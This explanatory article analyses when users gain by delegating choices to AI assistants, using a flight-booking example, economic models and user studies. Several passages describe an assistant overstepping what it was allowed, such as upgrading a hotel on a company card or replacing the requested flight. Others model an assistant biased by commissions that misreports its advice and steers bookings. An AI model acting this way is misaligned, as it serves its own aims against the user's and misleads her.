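# Delegating the choice of action to an AI assistant: when it should hand control back, and how trust is built and lost

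## What does it mean to let an assistant choose the action?

Delegating to an AI assistant means letting it choose an action and carry it out without the user approving it first. This differs from giving the assistant an order or asking its opinion. The user has to decide when to delegate, and the assistant has to decide when to hand a choice back. Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics and human-computer interaction have studied both problems with mathematical models and experiments on people.

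Suppose a user has to be in Lisbon by noon on Tuesday, and her assistant can search for flights and pay for them. If she finds the 8:05 direct flight herself and tells the assistant to buy it, she is giving an instruction. If she asks which flight to take and then decides for herself, she is getting advice. If she writes "get me to Lisbon by Tuesday noon" and learns which flight she is on when the confirmation arrives, she is delegating the choice. The difference between advice and delegation depends on whether the user approves the choice before the assistant acts, not on how much work the assistant does. An assistant that compares four hundred fares, fills in every form and then waits for the user to tap "approve" has still only given advice, though a user who taps without reading has come close to delegating.

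Suppose a suitable trip is worth 10 to the user, in units that matter only for comparison. If she does everything herself, she always succeeds, but the effort subtracts 4, so she ends up with 6. If she delegates, explaining what she needs subtracts 1, and the assistant may book the wrong day or nothing at all. She ends up with 9 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The example doesn't assign values to instruction and advice, which leave part of the work with her.

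The assistant's autonomy is the range of actions it may choose without asking, for example any flight under €300 but no hotels. The assistant hands back control when it asks the user to make a choice it could have made within that range. For example, it might find a cheap flight that lands at 11:50 and a more expensive one that lands at 10:30, and ask which one the user prefers. The user overrides the assistant by stopping or replacing an action it has chosen, such as paying for a connection through Frankfurt. When the user's rules require approval, asking for it does not count as handing back control, because the assistant was never allowed to make that choice alone.

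Consumer products in late 2026 mix these arrangements, and people already use them to book travel (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). But their unprompted background research uses read-only tools, and users can write rules that block an action or require approval for it (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), so when a user buys a flight that way, the agent's role counts as advice, however much of the shopping it did.

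### Narrowing and widening the task

An assistant given a task still has to decide what the task is. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 paper, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, built a theory of delegation around this point. A client delegates when she makes the action of another agent, the contractor, part of her own plan. She delegates both an action and the result it should bring about, and she can specify the pair more or less fully. In closed delegation she specifies everything and expects the contractor only to execute it, which amounts to giving an instruction. In open delegation she gives only a result or an abstract action, and the contractor has to work out how to achieve it.

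People leave tasks open partly to save effort or because they lack a skill, but Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on the client's ignorance of the world. A user who writes her request on Sunday cannot know which flights will still have seats on Monday, so she may be unable to give complete instructions. She can also leave the timing open. "Buy if the fare drops below €150" sets the condition for acting, while "buy when it makes sense" leaves the condition to the assistant. She can check the ticket herself, leave the check to the assistant or a third party, or skip it. On this account, a contractor, such as the assistant, has more autonomy when the task is more open, when the client gives up checks or passes them to the contractor, and when the client hands over more decisions. A user can allow freedom on one of these and keep control of another, for instance by accepting any flight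 but reading every confirmation.

The contractor can then take less autonomy than the client offered if it lacks the competence, the knowledge or the right conditions. This is handing back control, as described above. It can also do more than the client asked, or something else. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five kinds of help, and the table shows each one for the request "book the 8:05 direct flight to Lisbon on Tuesday".

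| Kind of help | What the contractor does | On the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly the delegated task | Buys the 8:05 |
| Overhelp | More than the task, with the client's plan unchanged | Buys the 8:05 and a seat on the airport bus |
| Critical help | Reaches the result by a different action | Finds the 8:05 at risk of a strike and buys another airline's 8:40 |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the action and does more | Buys the 8:40 and the bus seat |
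| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client overlooked, in place of the task | Sees that her passport expires on Monday, buys no flight and books a renewal appointment |

All five assume that the assistant shares the user's goals, since the theory sets aside agents with goals of their own. Conflict can still arise. A well-meant switch from the 8:05 to the 8:40 may break a part of the plan the assistant never saw, such as a colleague's arrangement to meet the 8:05. The assistant may believe a forty-minute connection is long enough when the user knows it is too short. Or the change may work but exceed what the user had allowed, as when an assistant upgrades a hotel room on a company card. Widening the task causes no trouble where both sides already know the user will accept it, and rules written in advance are one way to settle where she will not. Still, an assistant that can see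 that an order is a mistake is also more likely to return something the user did not expect.

### Delegation, augmentation and adaptation

Falcone and Castelfranchi define delegation by what the parties believe and intend. A more recent paper, *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026), defines it by what each party can do. Its model has a task, a user and an assistant. In each round, the user observes the situation and acts, which changes the task, and then the assistant does the same. This model is enough to distinguish several properties that people conflate when they call software "smart".

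An assistant offers delegation, in this sense, if the user and the assistant can both make at least one of the same changes to the task. For example, either of them can buy a ticket, which moves the task from "no ticket" to "ticket". Formally, there is a pair of task states s and s′ such that the user and the assistant each have an action with a positive probability of moving the task from s to s′. Augmentation requires a state that the assistant can reach but the user can't reach from any state with any action. If an airline releases a few seats at three in the morning and they sell within a second, having a ticket for one of them is such a state, because only the assistant is fast enough to buy one.

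An assistant adapts if past interactions change its policy, the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. It can take over a great deal of work without adapting. An assistant that weighs price against comfort, and shifts the weights after each trip, is adaptive. If an assistant has a fixed rule and looks up a saved preference for aisle seats, Gori and colleagues class it as reactive, even though its behaviour changes once the preference is on file. They also class a neural network as reactive if its training ended before use, even when its input includes the user's past actions.

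The definition of delegation also yields a measure. Count how often the assistant brought about a given change, and divide by the number of times either party did:

D = N(assistant) / (N(assistant) + N(user))

If the user and the assistant have booked ten trips together and the assistant bought the ticket for eight, D is 0.8. Gori and colleagues use the average of D over all such changes as a measure of the system's autonomy.

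D measures who acted, which can differ from who chose. If the user approved each of the eight bookings beforehand, D is still 0.8, although she made every decision and delegated nothing in the sense used here. D also counts only what happened, so an assistant with permission to book anything scores zero if the user always books first. The two theories also differ on tasks the user could not do alone. Falcone and Castelfranchi count these as delegation and expected software agents to be most useful for them, whereas Gori and colleagues' definitions would class them as augmentation. This difference does not affect the trip example, because the user can always book the trip herself.

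### Trust and reliance

Trust is the user's belief that the assistant will act well for her. Reliance is what she does, such as delegating a booking or accepting a recommendation. Falcone and Castelfranchi similarly distinguish the "potential for relying on" an agent, which they identify with trust, from the "decision to rely on" it. The potential consists of wanting the result, believing that the agent can achieve it and will do so in time, and preferring to get it that way. The decision adds the goals of getting the result through the agent and not doing the work oneself. Because they include a preference in trust, it is awkward to describe someone who thinks highly of an assistant but simply likes booking her own flights. It is easier to limit trust to the beliefs and use the preference to help explain reliance.

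How often a user delegates to an assistant is a poor measure of how much she trusts it. Campbell (2026) reported in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* that United Airlines decided in November 2026 to restrict AI agents from booking its flights, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules. A traveller who is certain that her assistant would pick the right United flight may still have to buy it herself, so she trusts the assistant without relying on it. Now suppose a user is in back-to-back meetings until the fares close and cannot book anything herself. She thinks the assistant has a one in five chance of getting the booking right. Delegating is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0, so she delegates even though she expects the assistant to fail.

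Trusting an assistant's ability is different from trusting its intentions. An assistant may find every fare in seconds while its maker earns a commission on one airline's tickets, so the user can be sure of its skill and still doubt that it shows her the best flight. Another assistant may have no stake in the sale but read "12:00" as midnight, and she would be right to trust its intentions and check its work. A record of smooth trips supports trust in ability much better than trust in intentions, since the assistant on commission would also get her to Lisbon, only on a flight she would not have picked. Falcone and Castelfranchi separate the belief that an agent has the power to do a task from the belief that it intends to. Their second belief is narrower than trust in intentions as meant here, because the assistant on commission does intend to book a flight.

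Either kind of trust helps the user only when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how well the assistant performs. If the assistant succeeds on eight trips in ten, she is best off believing that it succeeds that often.

### The trip as a decision process

Most formal work on delegation uses one of a small family of models. The simplest is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which a single decision-maker acts step by step and each action affects the next situation. Here the decision-maker is the assistant. The state is everything that matters now, including which flights have seats and at what price, what the user already holds, and how many days are left. The actions might be to buy a flight, wait a day or ask the user. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, such as the chance that the 8:05 sells out overnight if the assistant waits. The reward assigns a number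 to each step, and here the total is the 10 for a suitable trip minus the costs along the way. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "buy a direct flight if one lands before noon, otherwise ask".

Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. The total matters because a step that looks good on its own can spoil later ones, as when a cheap outbound flight leaves no way home on Wednesday. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the past matters, for example because the user refused a certain airline last month, the modeller includes that fact in the state.

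In this picture, the user is part of the assistant's environment. Gori and colleagues point out that if she responds differently because she has come to trust the assistant, or has stopped trusting it, the transition probabilities it is trying to learn also change. Good results may also be due to the user. If she fixes every bad booking without reporting it, the assistant's record will look excellent.

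A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, deals with states that the decision-maker cannot fully see, such as the user's trust. The assistant sees only signs of trust, such as whether the user reopens a booking to check it, and has to form a belief from them. Suppose it starts with even odds that she trusts it, and that a trusting user checks a booking 20% of the time and a wary one 80% of the time. When she checks, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that she trusts it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. Because trusting users sometimes check too, a good policy has to use the whole history of signs, which makes a POMDP much harder to solve than an MDP. Actions can also provide information about the hidden state, so the assistant may ask a question partly to learn about the user.

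So far the assistant has pursued the user's reward. In a Markov game, it need not. Two or more decision-makers all see the state, but each has its own reward, so the game can represent misalignment, a difference between what the assistant pursues and what the user wants. Suppose the assistant earns the commission from the earlier example. If the user never checks, its best policy is to sell her the flight that pays the commission. If she checks every booking and overrides those made for the commission, that policy earns it nothing, and it may as well buy the flight she wants. But then her checking is wasted effort, and she would do better to stop. Because each side's best policy depends on the other's, analysts often look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side gains by changing only its own. Here the user's equilibrium policy could be to check some bookings at random.

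A model with both hidden information and separate rewards is a partially observable stochastic game, the general form that Gori and colleagues adopt. They use it because an assistant usually cannot read the user's reward directly, and because a designer may want the assistant to give the user's long-term interest more weight than she does in the moment. Such games are often too large to solve, so researchers usually treat one party's policy as known, which turns the other party's problem back into an MDP or a POMDP. In the smallest version, the assistant succeeds with a fixed probability, and the user decides once whether to let it try.

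## When does a user gain by letting the assistant choose?

The simplest case is a single task that the assistant completes with probability p. Let r be the value of a suitable trip, e the effort of booking it alone, and c the effort of explaining it to the assistant. The user ends up with r − e if she books the trip herself. If she delegates, she ends up with pr − c on average. Delegating is better when

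p > 1 − (e − c)/r

With the values from the trip example (r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1), the threshold is 0.7. The user gets 6 by doing the work herself. On average, she gets 7 with an assistant that succeeds on eight trips in ten, and 5 with one that succeeds on six in ten.

The fraction in the formula is the effort she saves divided by the value of the trip. If the trip were worth 100 and took no more effort to book, the assistant would have to succeed more than 97% of the time. If explaining the trip took as much effort as booking it, she would gain nothing from even a perfect assistant. The formula holds only if she never fails herself and a failed booking loses her nothing but the trip. If she would get only nine trips in ten right, the threshold drops to 0.6. If she never fails but each of the assistant's failures leaves her with a useless ticket that cost her 5, the threshold rises to 0.8.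 If she cannot book at all, like the user stuck in meetings, the threshold is c/r, or 0.1.

The user decides whether to delegate based on her estimate of p, so an error in that estimate hurts her only if it puts her on the wrong side of the threshold. If she mistakes an 80% assistant for a 95% one, she loses nothing, because she would delegate either way. If she mistakes a 60% assistant for an 80% one, she delegates when she shouldn't and loses 1 per trip on average. She loses the same amount if she mistakes an 80% assistant for a 60% one and doesn't delegate. Users can make either mistake when they predict how an AI will choose.

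Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, say that a principal, the party who hands over a task, can gain by delegating to an agent that is more capable, knows more, or has less valuable uses for its time. The agent needs enough freedom to use these advantages, but that freedom causes trouble if its goals differ from the principal's. The formula combines all of this in p, so a booking that fails because the assistant misread a date counts the same as one that fails because it was seeking a commission. If the assistant's advantage is that it knows more, the user can instead ask it what it knows and then decide for herself.

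### Asking a biased assistant, or letting it decide

In a simple example, a user has to choose how flexible a ticket to buy, on a scale from 0 for the cheapest fare to 1 for a fully refundable one. The best choice depends on how likely the flight is to change, which only the assistant knows. As far as she can tell, every point between 0 and 1 is equally likely to be the best. Her loss is the square of the distance between the ticket she gets and the best one, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. The assistant earns a commission, and the ticket it prefers is always 0.1 above the best one for her. This gap is its bias, b, and she knows its size.

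If she delegates, the assistant buys a ticket that is 0.1 too high every time, and she loses 0.1², or 0.01. If she decides without any information, her best choice is 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Asking for advice falls between the two. If she believed every number the assistant gave her, it would report 0.1 more than the truth. If she expected this and subtracted 0.1, the assistant would do better by adding 0.2. She can never take an exact number at face value, because the assistant always gains by exaggerating slightly. A vague report can still be honest, because the assistant could exaggerate it only by a large amount. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves that in every equilibrium the adviser in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies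 errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof.

With a bias of 0.1, the best equilibrium has two intervals, divided at 0.3. The assistant reports "low" when the truth is below 0.3, and the user buys the midpoint, 0.15. Otherwise it reports "high", and she buys 0.65. When the truth is 0.2, the assistant would like her to buy 0.3. Reporting "low" gets it within 0.15 of that, while "high" would overshoot by 0.35, so it has no reason to lie. When the truth is 0.3, it would like her to buy 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65. Both reports then suit it equally well, which is why the boundary is there. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule that each interval must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. There is only room for two intervals, because three would need a scale at least 1.2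 long and this one runs from 0 to 1.

The average squared miss within an interval is its width squared, divided by 12. The user's expected loss from the best advice is therefore (0.3 × 0.3² + 0.7 × 0.7²)/12, or about 0.031, three times the loss from delegating. Advice can also turn out worse than this, because there is always an equilibrium in which the assistant tells the user nothing and she ignores it. By the assistant's own standard, its expected loss from the best advice is about 0.041, compared with zero if it chooses the ticket itself. Both would be better off if she could promise not to correct for the bias, and by delegating she in effect makes that promise.

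Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with it if the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The table gives the user's expected loss for different biases on the ticket scale.

| Bias | Delegate | Best advice | Decide uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
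| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Advice carries no information when the bias is 0.25 or more. Delegation remains the best choice until the bias reaches about 0.289, where its square equals 1/12. Above that, the user should decide for herself, even though she knows nothing. This limit falls as she learns more. If she already knows that the best ticket lies within a range 0.2 wide, her loss from deciding alone is about 0.003, and a bias of 0.1 is too large for delegation to be worthwhile.

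The ranking also reverses if the assistant is penalized for saying false things, as a company might be for false advertising. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the penalty is k times the square of the gap between the claim and the truth. With k = 0.25 and a bias of 0.1, if the truth is below about 0.62, the assistant exaggerates by an amount that the user can work out and subtract. Above that point, it always claims the maximum. Her overall expected loss is about 0.0045, less than half of what she loses by delegating. When k is 0.25 or higher, asking for advice beats delegating at every level of bias.

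Dessein found that someone who delegates a decision but keeps a veto is typically worse off than someone who delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One likely reason is that an assistant that expects the user to reject an unusual ticket will buy an ordinary one, even when it knows the unusual one suits her better. However, the agent in Dessein's model never makes mistakes, and catching mistakes is a large part of why people want to override an AI assistant. Limiting the assistant's range in advance has a clearer benefit. If the user forbids any ticket above 0.9, the assistant buys 0.9 whenever it would have preferred a higher one, and her expected loss falls from 0.010 to about 0.0087.

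A yes-or-no decision can't be slightly wrong, so the test for delegating is stricter. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) describes a principal who can act on an algorithm's prediction or leave the decision to an agent with private information. Delegating strictly helps her only if she would make the same choice as the agent after seeing that information. The assistant in the ticket example would fail this test, because it always buys a ticket slightly above the one the user would choose.

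### Who looks into the options

So far we have assumed that the assistant has its information from the start. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) let both sides decide how much effort to put into learning about the options. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who has not studied the options does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could lead to a much worse option. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. So does an assistant whose user has to approve every purchase but has no time to look at other flights. Aghion and Tirole expect this to happen more often when the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent.

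Let B be the value of the user's favourite option and α the share of B she can expect from the assistant's favourite. Let U and A be the probabilities that the user and the assistant, respectively, find out what the options are worth. If she keeps the right to decide, she expects

UB + (1 − U)AαB

minus the cost of her own research. With B = 10, α = 0.8, U = 0.5 and A = 0.6, this comes to 7.4 before that cost. If she delegates, she can stop looking. The assistant has more reason to look, because she can no longer overrule what it finds. If A rises to 0.9 as a result, she expects 0.9 × 0.8 × 10, or 7.2. Delegating is then better if her own research would have cost her more than 0.2.

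Delegating produces this extra initiative only if the assistant puts in more effort when its choice is more likely to be followed, as a human employee might. If a developer has fixed how many sites the assistant searches for each request, delegating will not make it search more, and the user saves only her own effort.

If the assistant's effort depends on its autonomy, the user may want to shape that autonomy to encourage effort. *Benefiting from bias* (Ball and Gao) derives which decisions a principal should allow when a biased agent can exert effort to learn the facts. The best set caps high decisions and leaves a gap around the decision the agent would favour before learning anything. Without that safe default, the agent has more to gain from finding out which side of the gap to choose. Under some conditions on how much effort learning takes, the principal does better with a slightly biased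 agent than with an unbiased one. In the ticket example, the user might rule out the mid-range fares that an uninformed assistant would pick, although this sometimes excludes the ticket that is best for both of them.

### Delegating every decision, or only some

The economic models usually assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, drop this assumption and ask when an AI is aligned enough to delegate to. The answer depends on the assistant's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), value alignment (how closely its goals match the user's) and reach (which problems and options it has access to). They add these to the model one at a time, starting with an assistant that shares the user's values and faces the same decisions.

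In their terms, the user "values" the assistant if, for every possible decision, she expects letting it choose to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself. She "totally trusts" it if, for any quantity and any threshold, learning that the assistant expects the quantity to be at least that high would make her expect so too. For instance, if she learned that it expects a fare to save her at least €100, she would expect the same. This kind of trust concerns only the assistant's beliefs, since its values are the same as hers. The two conditions are equivalent by their Theorem 3.2, which they take from *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021).

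Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two possible states of the world. Suppose these are a strike on Tuesday and no strike, and the user considers them equally likely. If a strike is coming, the assistant is 80% confident of it. If not, it is 90% confident that there won't be one. The user has to take the train, which is the right choice if there is a strike, or the plane, which is right if there isn't. She gains 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong, so on her own she expects 0 from either. The assistant expects 0.6 from the train when a strike is coming and 0.8 from the plane when it isn't, so it chooses correctly in both cases, and she expects 1 from delegating. She would also let it make any other decision that depends on the strike, because its beliefs are closer to the truth than hers in either state.

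The user can let the assistant choose without adopting its opinion. If she learned that it was 80% confident of a strike, she would be certain of one, because it is never that confident when no strike is coming. Dorst and colleagues designed their condition for "modest" experts like this assistant, who are not sure that their own opinions deserve deference. An older principle, Reflection, requires the user to adopt exactly the opinion she learns the expert has, and she cannot satisfy it if she thinks the expert might be modest.

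Delegating every decision requires total trust. Suppose that when the assistant expects a deal to save at least €100, the user thinks such deals save €60 on average. If the assistant chooses between the deal and a guaranteed €99, it will take the deal whenever it expects €100 or more, and by her estimate she would do better to take the €99 herself. Her trust has to cover the assistant's estimates of amounts as well as its probabilities. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible states in which a person defers to an expert about how likely things are and still expects to lose by letting it choose. She gives the states probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and a bet on them pays 29, −3 and −13. The expert would take the bet whichever of its possible opinions it held, but she expects to lose 0.26 on it.

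Theorem 3.4 allows the assistant's values to differ from the user's. A user who learned exactly what the assistant believes and wants would be willing to delegate every decision to it only if it shared all her strict preferences between actions. Also, whenever the assistant thought one event more likely than another, she would have to think the first at least as likely as the second.

The proof uses a decision built to expose any disagreement. Suppose that, given one particular set of beliefs and values the assistant might have, the user would want the 8:05 and the assistant would want the 8:40. The decision has two options, which lead to these different flights only if the assistant has those beliefs and values, and to the same result otherwise. The assistant picks the 8:40, and the user would have done better by choosing for herself. Delegating every decision would include delegating this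 one, so a single disagreement rules it out. The assistant with a bias of 0.1 fails for this reason. When the best ticket is 0.52 and the only ones left are 0.5 and 0.6, it buys the 0.6. The user can still gain by letting this assistant choose from the whole scale.

The theorem requires that the range of decisions be wide enough to include such constructions, and that the assistant be certain of its own beliefs and values. The assistant in the strike example isn't certain of its own beliefs. If it knew that it was 80% confident of a strike, it could work out that there would be one. Because it lacks this certainty, the user can delegate every decision to it even though she would disagree with it about the odds.

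Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to show that delegating can still be worthwhile when the user disagrees with the assistant's probabilities, if the range of decisions is narrow. The bet costs x and pays 1 if it rains, and the user does not yet know x. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The assistant will report either 60% or 40%, and she considers it so underconfident that 60% would convince her that it will rain and 40% that it won't. At prices between 0.4 and 0.6, the assistant buys the bet only when its report would convince her that it will rain. At other prices, it does what she would have done without its information. She therefore never expects to lose by delegating. But if the price is 0.9 and the assistant reports 60%, it doesn't buy the bet, although she would want to after hearing the report.

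As the conference version by Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) makes clear, the user and the assistant in this example share values and disagree only about beliefs. The example therefore gives no evidence that delegation survives a conflict of values, although the ticket example does. It also compares delegating only with deciding alone. The user could instead ask the assistant for its estimate, which it has no reason to misreport because it shares her values. On hearing 60%, she would buy the bet at 0.9 and gain 0.1, which she misses by delegating. Delegation is the better choice here only if the burden of listening and deciding outweighs what she would gain from it.

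### Accuracy, misalignment and reach

In practice, a user can delegate without being willing to delegate everything. She only needs the assistant to do well on average over the decisions that are likely to come up. Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She can open it and get what is inside, or leave it and get 0. Without help, she should always open it, for an average of 2. The assistant learns one of the two values not in the box. If it shared her values, delegating to it would give her about 2.33 on average. But it is biased, and values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. It therefore opens some boxes it should leave and leaves some it should open, and her average falls to about 1.92. The better information raises her average by 0.33, but the misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she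 should open the box herself.

A user can gain by delegating to an assistant that has the same beliefs and values but access to more options. In another of their examples, the player has access to three kinds of box, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last kind closed and averages 0.67. The assistant follows the same rule but also has access to two better kinds, with averages of 2.5 and 5, so it averages 1.9. She would gain by delegating even if the assistant charged a fee of 1. For a traveller, the extra boxes might be seats that an airline releases at three in the morning.

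Delegating can also expose a user to worse problems than she would otherwise face. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of high-stakes automated negotiations, which a person might never face without an AI. An assistant could choose well in these negotiations and still leave its user worse off than if she had stayed out of them. A test in which the user and the assistant solve the same problems can therefore lead to the wrong decision about whether to delegate, because the assistant may face different problems once it is in use.

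### How much depends on the assumptions

The framework assumes that the user and the assistant maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds in practice, especially for neural networks, whose preferences may be inconsistent or change with the context, but they reply that the ideal case gives people a standard to aim for. They also argue that if delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment even when the assistant is transparent and rational, delegating to an opaque one can only be harder.

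The second reply supports their conclusion about delegating everything better than their conclusion about delegating some things. The case for delegating some things depends on the user predicting how the assistant will choose, and an assistant whose preferences change with the context could behave well on the decisions she has seen and badly on the next one. A transparent and rational assistant would be easier to predict, so assuming one may make this kind of delegation look safer than it is.

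The user also has to estimate the assistant's values. Korinek and Balwit point out that misalignment can arise when she works out what she wants, when she conveys it, or when the assistant turns it into actions, so knowing the goal that a developer gave the assistant is not enough. In the ticket example, a user who is unsure of the assistant's bias should average her loss over the possible biases. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that the bias is 0.6 instead of 0.1, and the assistant can buy tickets beyond 1 on the scale. Her expected loss from delegating then rises from 0.01 to 0.08, which is almost as bad as deciding with no information. Forbidding tickets above 0.9 would cut the loss to about 0.043, so the limit helps her far more than it did when she knew the bias.

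For small decisions that recur often, she can set aside the question of values and look at results. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating the choice between delegating and deciding alone as a learning problem, in which she tries both and gradually favours whichever has worked better. In their preliminary simulations, a standard method of this kind settled on the better choice as long as the rewards did not vary too much. They expect it to be less useful as the stakes rise, and the one-task formula shows how much more evidence she would need. When a trip is worth 10, the assistant has to succeed more than 70% of the time, and an assistant with a success rate of just 70% would have less than a 5% chance of getting nine trips in a row right. When a trip is worth 100, the threshold is 97%, and she would need to see 99 successful trips in a row to have equally strong evidence.

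## What do people hand over in practice, and when do they take it back?

To use the one-task formula, a user needs to know how often the assistant succeeds, but in practice she has to estimate this from a few results, often while the work is still going on. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied how well people do this in a quiz tournament, where it is easy to tell who was right. Over 24 matches, 23 experienced quiz players competed in nine teams. Before each round, every team picked two AI teammates. The 16 AI agents were built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

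Some of the questions involve delegation. A moderator reads out clues that start hard and get easier, and any player, human or AI, can interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earns 10 points. A wrong answer before the end of the question loses 5 and shuts the whole team out of that question. Nobody on the team sees the AI's answer before it counts. A team that doesn't want to take this risk can mute an AI for the rest of the game. In one game, the opening clue was about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. One team's AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute it.

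The AIs got 29.4% of these answers wrong and the humans 20.0%. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late. The other 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average in a game of twenty.

These figures make the players look worse than they were. The "best moment" is the one a team would choose if it knew every question and every AI answer in advance. A real team usually needs to see some wrong answers before it has a reason to mute, and by then it has already lost points. Muting after one or two bad answers avoids that loss, but the team may give up a good teammate that was unlucky.

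The same players also took advice on other questions. Each team agreed on an answer, saw its two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Over 1,440 such decisions, Gor and colleagues found that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and let an AI mislead them in 1.5%. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the other AI's correct one 60.7% of the time. When humans and AIs disagreed, going by the confidence scores was barely better than guessing.

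Teams could still use a muted AI as an adviser, so they could draw on its knowledge even if they didn't trust it to decide when to answer. Taking advice sometimes came close to delegation, since teams that had no answer, or little confidence in their own, adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. These results come from experts playing for about two hours on questions that the organisers picked to exploit the weaknesses of both people and AIs, so the error rates may be quite different in ordinary work.

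### Expecting the assistant to choose as the user would

When the best choice depends on the user's tastes rather than on a right answer, as in a quiz, she has to predict what the assistant would choose for her. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested such predictions in a laboratory. Participants made choices about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, with real money at stake. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user in the same problems, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close.

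In every problem, participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The researchers call this anthropomorphic projection. Participants also expected the AI to choose much as they had themselves, which the researchers call self-projection. Participants with more experience of generative AI did not predict GPT-4o's choices any better.

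Their model shows how these errors affect delegation. Let ω stand for the best action for a user with average tastes, given the facts of the problem. A particular user's best action is ω + θ, where θ is the difference her own tastes make. The AI takes ω + b, where b is its bias, but she expects it to take

ω + rb + ρθ

where r and ρ lie between 0 and 1. If r is 1 and ρ is 0, her prediction is right. A lower r means that she sees only part of the bias, and a higher ρ means that she thinks the AI has allowed for her tastes when it hasn't. Her loss is the square of the miss, as in the ticket example.

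A user with average tastes (θ = 0) who sees half of the AI's bias (r = 0.5) loses 0.083 if she chooses a ticket with no information. If the AI's bias is 0.6, she sees a bias of 0.3 and expects to lose 0.3², or 0.09, by delegating, so she decides for herself. If a developer then reduces the bias to 0.5, she expects to lose about 0.063, so she delegates, and in fact loses 0.25. The improvement triples her loss because she underestimates the remaining bias and delegates to an AI that still chooses worse than she would. In the same model, a user with unusual tastes can do better than one with ordinary tastes, because she is less likely to delegate by mistake.

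The model predicts over-delegation, but He and colleagues did not observe it, because nobody in the experiment delegated anything. Newer AIs may also make choices closer to what people expect. The errors people make by projecting their own tastes onto an AI are likely to last longer, since two people with opposite tastes cannot both be right about how the same AI will answer the same request. He and colleagues found that people project their tastes onto other people about as strongly as onto AIs.

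### High trust without full delegation

In one study, students seldom said they would delegate a task fully to an AI. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, recruited 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them in computer science and engineering. Each student watched seven videos of everyday activities. For each video, they answered a question about the order of events and then saw an answer that the researchers presented as an AI's. They then rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4 and said how they would handle a similar video in future. In 58.7% of the 392 trials, students said they would use the AI and check its output. They said they would reject its help in 29.1% and delegate fully in 12.2%.

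For these students, trust was nearly necessary for delegating, but not sufficient. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of reliance were about 15 times as high. Students delegated fully only three times when they rated their trust at 2 or lower. But they kept control in 79.3% of the trials where they rated their trust at 3 or 4. Even at the maximum rating, they chose to check in 37 trials and to delegate fully in only 27.

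The study measured only what students said they would do, and saying they would check took no effort. In the trip example, a user who repeats the assistant's whole search to check its booking saves no effort by delegating. Some of the students who said they would check would probably not do so if they had to do the work. The students also chose to delegate more as the session went on, without a matching rise in trust. Chiatti and colleagues could not tell whether this shift came from familiarity, learning or fatigue.

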